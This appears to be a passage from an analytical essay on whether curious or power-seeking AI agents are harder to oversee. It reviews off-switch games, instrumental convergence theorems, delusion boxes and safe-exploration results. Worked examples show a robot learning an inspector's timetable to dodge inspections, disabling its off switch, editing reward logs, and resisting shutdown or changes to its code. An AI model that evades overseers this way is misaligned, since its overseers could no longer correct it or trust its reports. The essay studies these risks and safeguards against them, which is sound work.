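The main theorems don't cover gathering information, because an optimal policy in a fully observed world already takes the best action in every state and has nothing to find out. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues measure a bounded agent's power by the best policy it knows. In their example, an agent can reach five end states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single action among 10^(10¹⁰) others. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows nothing about this world gets 0.5 on average. Once it can find the three easy end states, it gets 0.75, so it has gained power although nothing outside it has changed. If it could find all five, it would get 0.83.

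This measure can also reverse the ranking of places by power. A perfect agent has more power on the right-hand path because it leads to the hidden end states, but a bounded agent has more power on the left, where it can find both end states.

### Power and empowerment

Empowerment, the number of bits by which an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, seems similar to POWER, and the two often rise together. When a robot computes empowerment from its own beliefs, reading the lift diagram raises it from 0 to 1.6 bits, and the average value of the best floor the robot can choose rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But empowerment depends on how many actions ahead the agent looks, and Turner and colleagues show that in some worlds it keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even.

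Empowerment can also fail to measure control over the route. Suppose a robot passes through one of two corridors and ends in one of two rooms. In the first building, each corridor leads to its own room. In the second, both corridors lead to both rooms. The robot has one bit of empowerment in either building, whether it looks one step ahead or two. But in the second building it can combine the better corridor with the better room. If each corridor and each room is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best route is worth about 1.33 on average in the second building and 1.23 in the first.

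Empowerment can serve as an agent's reward, but POWER is a statistic about many possible goals, and an agent with one goal has no reason to maximise it. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of three quarters and another to a POWER of two thirds, but the lower-POWER action is best for two thirds of random reward functions.

### Biases and guarantees

Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people don't intend to try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. An agent that wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its mind first.

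Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent with random desires would choose. Unlike Tarsney's agent, it can care about how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up, so it might dislike having read the diagram. In a single decision between two options, its desires are equally likely to favour either one. Gallow finds three biases in larger decisions: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards options that lead to more choices later. These biases can be small. In one example, the agent picks among three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

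The third bias favours information, because an agent that looks first can adapt its action to what it finds. Suppose the robot in the lift cares only about which floor it reaches and whether it has read the diagram, and the value of each combination is drawn independently from the same bell curve. If it reads the diagram, it can expect the best of three values, and otherwise the average of three others, so it will read about 81 per cent of the time. Tarsney's agent, by contrast, always reads. Gallow's first bias can work in the opposite direction, because an agent that improves its own thinking may find it hard to predict its later choices.

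A bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards safety either. Gallow imagines an agent that can end the game alive or play Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice each time it survives. An agent with random desires will usually play, because most possible plans begin with playing.

Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike power for its own sake, and that this would rule out absolute convergence. But someone who knows nothing about the agent should think it just as likely to like power for its own sake, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. A more basic reply to Gallow is that it is unrealistic to treat the values an agent assigns to different worlds as independent. An agent that wants parcels delivered will usually value two worlds similarly if the same parcels arrive in both, whether or not it read a diagram on the way. This makes it more like Tarsney's agent,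 but the reply relies on an assumption about the agent's goals.

### How much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the third claim supports the prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may want power but not enough to destroy every rival.

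Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions is harder to answer. Suppose an engineer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that implied most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown now implies that most favour entering Dreamland. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, but then the prediction about shutdown also depends on what the agent values rather than on how many states there are.

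An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that we can infer little from the theorems about how people will design AI systems, and that they use simple forms of reinforcement learning to model agents clever enough to take over the world. Swapping an agent's rewards produces a different agent. For example, a man who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky that he didn't rob her, even if most rearrangements of his values would have made him a robber.

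Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Tarsney replies more modestly that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney is right about the stakes, but the reply answers Thorstad only if "power-seeking" here means seeking power over humanity and not just keeping options open.

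*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the language model OLMo-3 at 16 points in its training on 76 tasks involving behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. The share of answers that showed this kind of reasoning rose from 25 per cent before reinforcement learning and preference training to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics. More training on a goal did not steadily produce more talk of power, contrary to a simple reading of the convergence thesis. However, two AI judges agreed on only 69 per cent of the answers, and the test measured what the model wrote, not what it would do. None of the tasks tested whether the model sought information.

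### When does the search end?

Suppose the first bit of knowledge about a problem takes one unit of resources, each further bit takes twice as many as the last, and a unit put to other uses is worth 0.001 to the agent. An instrumental seeker wants knowledge in order to avoid mistakes. If each bit halves the mistakes that remain, the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so the agent should stop after five bits, having used 31 units. An agent that values every bit at 1 for its own sake should continue to the tenth, using 1,023 units in total. An agent that values only knowledge has no other use for resources, so it never has a reason to stop.

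Terminal curiosity doesn't always lead that far, and an instrumental seeker can want unlimited resources for other reasons.

| Terminal goal | Reason to keep learning | Reason to keep gathering resources |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one parcel | Until the route is good enough | Very little |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Until better methods stop paying | No limit |
| Know the plan of one building | Until the plan is complete | Very little |
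| Know as many digits of π as possible | No limit | No limit |

The important difference is whether the goal has an upper limit. Information gain about a fixed set of possible buildings is limited, unlike surprise. An agent rewarded for compression progress might need only an encryption device, but would have a reason to build more.

Even the third row applies only to an agent that accepts being nearly sure. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question with a definite answer. If the agent wants to maximize its chance of success, another computer always helps a little.

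Bostrom holds that an AI that wants only to calculate digits of π would often have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove possible threats, which might include people. Gallow replies that such an agent might prefer not to take time away from its calculations. Its preference depends on how it discounts the future. If an agent could double its speed by spending a year building new computers, then after two years it would have calculated more digits than if it had never stopped. It should build them if it cares equally about every digit it will ever calculate, but keep calculating if it cares mainly about this week's digits.

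### The world, rivals and overseers

An agent that gathers resources takes them from somewhere, but it can learn about the world without leaving anyone else with less. When the robot reads the lift diagram, other robots can still read it. Tarsney says that power in general needn't come at others' expense either. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

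Knowledge of other agents is more likely to be useful in such contests. Suppose one robot hides in one of two rooms and another may search only one of them. Each wins half the time. If the searcher gains one bit of information, which room the other is in, its chance of winning rises from one half to one and the hider's falls to zero. If the searcher were instead bringing the other robot a spare battery, the same information would help both.

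Knowing what others expect can even leave an agent worse off. In another of Gallow's examples, a predictor that is always right has already given an agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand over one. The agent chooses whichever action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It will hand over the paperclip if it doesn't know the prediction and keep it if it does. An agent that foresees this will give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction, and finish with 9 instead of none.

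Overseers differ from ordinary rivals because they can stop or change the agent. Suppose a robot is forbidden to enter the basement, and an inspector comes on a random half of days. The robot gains 3 by going in if nobody comes and loses 10 if the inspector catches it. It would lose 3.5 a day on average by going in, so it stays out. If it learns the inspector's timetable, it can go in only on the other days, for an average gain of 1.5 a day. The inspections still take place, but they no longer deter or detect the robot's visits.

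A robot that has no use for the basement gains nothing from knowing the timetable, so this knowledge is less convergent than the lift diagram. If being overridden is a loss whatever an agent's goal, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, the knowledge would be useful to far more agents. That paper avoids Gallow's objection because it assumes nothing about how goals are distributed, but it accepts that this kind of argument shows only the direction of an incentive, not its size. How hard an agent would work to learn about its overseers depends on how often they would interfere with what it wants and what it would lose if they noticed it looking.

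## Would a curious AI be easier or harder to oversee?

A curious robot can learn an inspector's timetable and use it to avoid inspection, but it can also learn from the inspector what people want. If it cares about what they want, it has a reason to let them correct it.

### Learning from the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

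Suppose the parcel robot plans to clear a corridor by throwing out some old boxes. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner would be glad, which is worth 6, and a 30 per cent chance that the boxes matter, in which case throwing them out is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 1.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner knows what is in the boxes, the robot will throw them out only when that is worth 6, so waiting is worth 4.2 on average. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving its off switch working.

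The gain is the value of information. The owner's decision is a free observation about what the owner wants, like the phone call to the woman who might be out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the plan's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of that value go ahead. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

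The result depends on what the robot cares about. If its only terminal goal is to deliver parcels, it learns nothing from a shutdown about how to deliver more of them. The same is true of a robot that treats the person as a source of random shutdowns. The argument that curiosity makes an AI easier to oversee therefore applies only to curiosity about what people want, in an agent that already wants to serve them.

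The incentive also shrinks as the robot learns. The table repeats the calculation for a robot that has studied the owner and become more confident in its plan. The last column gives the owner's error rate above which the robot would do better to act at once, assuming the owner is equally likely to decide wrongly whether the plan is good or bad.

| Confidence in the plan | Acting at once | Waiting for an owner who never errs | Highest error rate the robot accepts |
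|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 4.2 | 42% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 5.4 | 16% |
| 99% | 5.84 | 5.94 | 1.7% |

Few people are right more than 98 per cent of the time about anything complicated, so a robot that knows its owner very well has little reason to wait. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot will reason the same way about any adult whose judgement it rates below its own, even if that rating is wrong.

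Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value for the person, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

They also point out that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. Suppose the owner of the boxes errs 10 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth about 3.5. Suppose also that the robot could settle the question by searching the owner's files, and that this would be worth 3.7 after subtracting 0.5 for the time it takes. Even a robot whose only goal is to serve its owner would disable the switch and search the files.

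### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI obtains code that works on just one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides want the highest payoff. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

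| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person has to decide from the version number alone. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and refuse on version 1.0, where modern code would crash the computer. This plan averages 1.75, and it is the only optimal one. So even an AI that shares the person's goal exactly, and knows that the person is rational, will sometimes bypass the off switch.

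The problem disappears if the AI can tell the person which code it has. It can then wait every time, and the person will run only code that works, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. They also prove that there is an optimal plan in which the AI never defers if the person can report everything to it.

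Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an AI that always asks. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the AI send slightly longer messages can have the same effect.

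These results suggest that how much a curious AI reports matters as much as how much it learns. An AI that knows everything its overseer knows has no need to ask, but if it passes on everything it has found, it can leave the decision to the overseer. An AI that has read ten thousand documents can't pass on all of them, and it may have an incentive not to. Garber and colleagues show that if the person ignores what the AI's question implies, better information can leave the pair worse off, so the AI could gain by keeping the person less informed.

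Bypassing the switch is good for the person in the file example, as long as the payoffs include everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave something out. They also model only one round, in which asking takes no time or effort. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### No use for false inputs

Another hopeful argument concerns agents that value knowledge for its own sake. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. A parcel robot that could edit its delivery log would have one.

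They argue that most kinds of agent would use the box. An agent that maximises reward would set its reward to the maximum and leave it there. It would do so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeded

1/(2 − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it expects 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure. An agent whose goal refers to what it observes would feed itself the observations that count as success, and one that wants to predict its inputs would make them predictable. But a knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself, and the box would hide a world that still has much to teach it. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

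These arguments are mostly informal, and Ring and Orseau label them "arguments" instead of proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that knowledge-seeking agents have a very specialised goal, whereas designers need to prevent self-delusion in agents built for other purposes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the result may depend on the delusion box being unable to produce truly random observations. The later knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter ignores random noise, so the result should not depend on that condition for this agent.

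An agent that won't falsify its own inputs is easier to oversee in one respect, because it has no reason to tamper with its sensors to get more reward. But the argument doesn't rule out the agent falsifying what its overseers see. The agent also has a reason to resist shutdown, which would end its learning. Ring and Orseau expect the knowledge-seeking agent to try to survive and to prevent the environment from changing its code, since after a bad change it could no longer choose informative actions. In the off-switch game, an agent that cares only about knowledge would gain nothing from waiting for its owner's decision unless that decision taught it more than carrying out its plan would.

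### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk proposed terminal curiosity as a safety measure when he launched xAI in 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. In his view, an AI that tried above all to understand the universe would therefore want humanity to continue.

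Scott Alexander quotes Musk's reasoning at greater length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk preferred curiosity to an explicit moral code because a designer who programs morality has to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI with a moral code might flip to the opposite one. He called the plan "the best thing I can come up with" for AI safety and said he would pause work on advanced AI if he could. By August 2026, he was explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026).

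Even if people are more interesting than rocks, the plan works only if leaving them alive and free is the best way to learn from them. Soares rejects this in a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, saying that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI could scan everyone and run simulations, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

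A curious AI could also lose interest in people. Suppose it would learn 1,000 units of knowledge from humanity in the first year and half as much in each later year, while another experiment using the same land and energy would yield a steady 10 units a year. From the eighth year, it would learn more from the other experiment. A defender of Musk could fairly reply that human societies keep producing new art, science and politics, so the yield might never fall that far. But this would protect people only while nothing else taught the AI more, and it gives the AI no reason to prefer a happy society to a miserable one that was equally hard to predict.

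Much also depends on how the designer defines curiosity. If the AI seeks complexity in the information-theoretic sense, it will prefer random noise to people. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system so that there are no atoms left whose positions it doesn't know. The encryption device shows a similar weakness in Schmidhuber's compression progress. A designer can reward behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost cities and exploring icy moons, but many different goals would produce that behaviour in training. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, concludes that making an AI maximally curious is about as hard as giving it human values, and that success would bring a worse result.

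Alexander's strongest objection is about oversight. If an AI follows orders, its owner can tell it to be as curious as possible and then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. But if curiosity is its terminal goal, an order to stop is an obstacle to learning. Designers who choose that goal therefore give up the ability to correct the AI and rely instead on a prediction about what a very capable mind will find interesting.

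### A drive that competes with its purpose

Designers may want a curiosity drive to help an agent through early training, even if they don't trust terminal curiosity. But the drive rewards learning even when it harms other people. A parcel robot that earns 1 for a delivery and 2 for a new observation might jam the lift with people inside to see what happens. The drive is useful to the designer because it makes the robot more capable, but harmful to the extent that the robot acts on it instead of on people's interests.

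The designer could switch off the curiosity drive once the robot can plan, and the robot would still investigate whatever it had reason to. This works if the drive has remained a separate part of the reward, but a robot that had come to value discovery for its own sake would have a reason to prevent the change.

Instrumental curiosity can also cause harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or just on the number someone enters at a keyboard. An agent that maximises expected reward could benefit from tampering with the number to find out.

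Suppose the parcel robot earns 0.6 per delivery and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that editing its log would earn it 1 every time. If it tries this once instead of making a delivery, it loses 0.55 on average. If the edit works, it gains 0.4 on every later delivery, which averages 0.02 per delivery given the 5 per cent chance of success. Trying the edit is therefore worthwhile if at least 28 deliveries remain afterwards. The robot doesn't need a preference for tampering to try it, because the calculation is the same as for the strange door.

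The paper's remedy is an agent that judges each plan by its worst result among the explanations the agent still finds plausible. If one of these is that rewards depend on operators being satisfied, the agent won't edit the log, because under that explanation editing it would earn almost nothing. This works only if the agent finds that explanation plausible. The same caution also makes the agent avoid harmless experiments, such as opening a strange door, because finding that the door leads nowhere would also be a loss under the worst explanation.

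### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that some forms of exploration are certain to end badly. Their theorem concerns "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose prospects, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually come arbitrarily close to the best available from whatever situation they are then in. This standard is modest in one way, because an agent that has fallen into a pit still meets it if nobody could do better from the bottom.

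The standard is also demanding because it covers every environment. Suppose the robot has driven down the staircase several times with poor results and decides never to do it again. Some possible environment matches everything the robot has seen, but gives maximum reward forever after one more trip down the stairs. A robot that never tries again would do badly in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every other course of action, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything.

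If each trip has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 trips is less than 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself. The proof assumes the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximum reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring.

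The theorem is mainly about danger to the agent, but it holds for any event, so it also matters for the safety of people nearby. If the robot keeps having opportunities to burn the building down, it will eventually do so unless it loses the ability. A weaker standard, which requires the agent to do well only on average over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

The theorem allows unlimited time, so it doesn't show how soon disaster will come, and it assumes that the agent never rules out any computable environment. More importantly, it doesn't cover a curious AI that explores only when it expects to benefit, because such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a 50% chance that this will never happen.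 Trying the action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. After a failure at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give the reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent should then stop, even though it may miss a much larger total reward.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he would never know for certain. An agent with instrumental curiosity can leave such questions unanswered. The theorem is therefore an argument against designing an agent to explore until it is certain of the best policy, but a much weaker argument against designing one that weighs each experiment by its likely results.

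Weighing the results helps only if the agent has some idea of the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for cases where the agent has none. Mentee explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information. Otherwise, it takes the actions it estimates are best. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also prove that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn.

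The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than the mentor and all three of these agents, while deferring to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps.

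Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe, but it could still fall into a trap because it wrongly believes it knows what to do, so Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee its safety overall. They think a mentor who can recognise every dangerous action should just veto those actions, which would interfere less with the agent. But a human mentor may avoid some dangers only because they would never think of doing anything so complicated, and they couldn't veto a danger they didn't recognise.

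Like the robot in the off-switch game, Mentee defers to people because they have something to teach it, and it defers less as it learns. An overseer who wants a permanent right to intervene therefore needs some other basis for that right.

### Persistence or curiosity?

Suppose a language agent has permission to read one folder and opens another. A simpler explanation than curiosity is that the agent was persisting with its task and the second folder looked useful. We would expect this if training rewards the agent for finishing and seldom penalises it for exceeding its permissions, even if it doesn't value the folder's contents in themselves. The agent may also have taken an instruction to finish the job as permission to open whatever the job required.

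The evidence on language agents makes over-persistence a better first guess than strong curiosity. The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often left complete solutions unopened, and Szeider's idle agents seldom asked their operator for information. Agents with a strong curiosity drive should have opened more of the solutions and asked more questions. However, neither experiment involved forbidden information, and stronger models may behave differently.

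An overseer can test the two explanations by giving the agent the useful part of the second folder in advance. An agent that was only persisting should then leave the folder shut. If it still opens the folder, and keeps opening others after finishing the task, a drive becomes more likely. The two explanations call for different remedies, even though the intrusion is the same for the people whose files the agent read.

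### Matching the safeguard to the motive

Suppose the parcel robot could enter a records room without permission. The room contains the tenants' schedules, which would improve its deliveries by 2, and many other records that wouldn't help with deliveries. One version of the robot is rewarded only for deliveries. Another also has a curiosity drive that gives it an intrinsic reward of 3 for reading the other records. The table shows what each robot would gain by going in. The penalty is an average that accounts for the chance that nobody notices.

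| Safeguard | Deliveries only | Deliveries and a curiosity drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Give the robot the schedules | 0 | 3 |
| Average penalty of 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Remove the bonus for these records | 2 | 2 |
| Give the schedules and remove the bonus | 0 | 0 |

Supplying the information removes the instrumental seeker's reason to go in, but the robot with the curiosity bonus still has a reason to read everything else. Removing the bonus affects only that second robot. After both changes, even a small penalty keeps both robots out. A lock also works on both, provided that neither can open it.

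If the owner notices only one visit in 20, a penalty has to exceed 40 to deter a robot that would gain 2 from a visit. A penalty that large makes it very valuable for the robot to learn when the owner is watching. The owner can't safely tell the robot, but can toss a coin each day, after the robot has chosen its route, to decide whether to watch, so that there is no timetable to learn.

If the robot's curiosity is a drive, the designer can cap the bonus, let it fade, or base it on the robot's progress with a fixed set of permitted subjects, as in Lidayan and colleagues' method. These changes need to come early, because a robot that already values discovery for its own sake may keep exploring after the bonus is gone. The designer would then have to use a lock, a penalty or retraining.

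An owner who doesn't know whether the robot visits tenants only to improve its deliveries can start by giving it the tenants' schedules. This does no harm if the tenants agree. If the visits continue, the owner knows that the robot wants something more than better deliveries.
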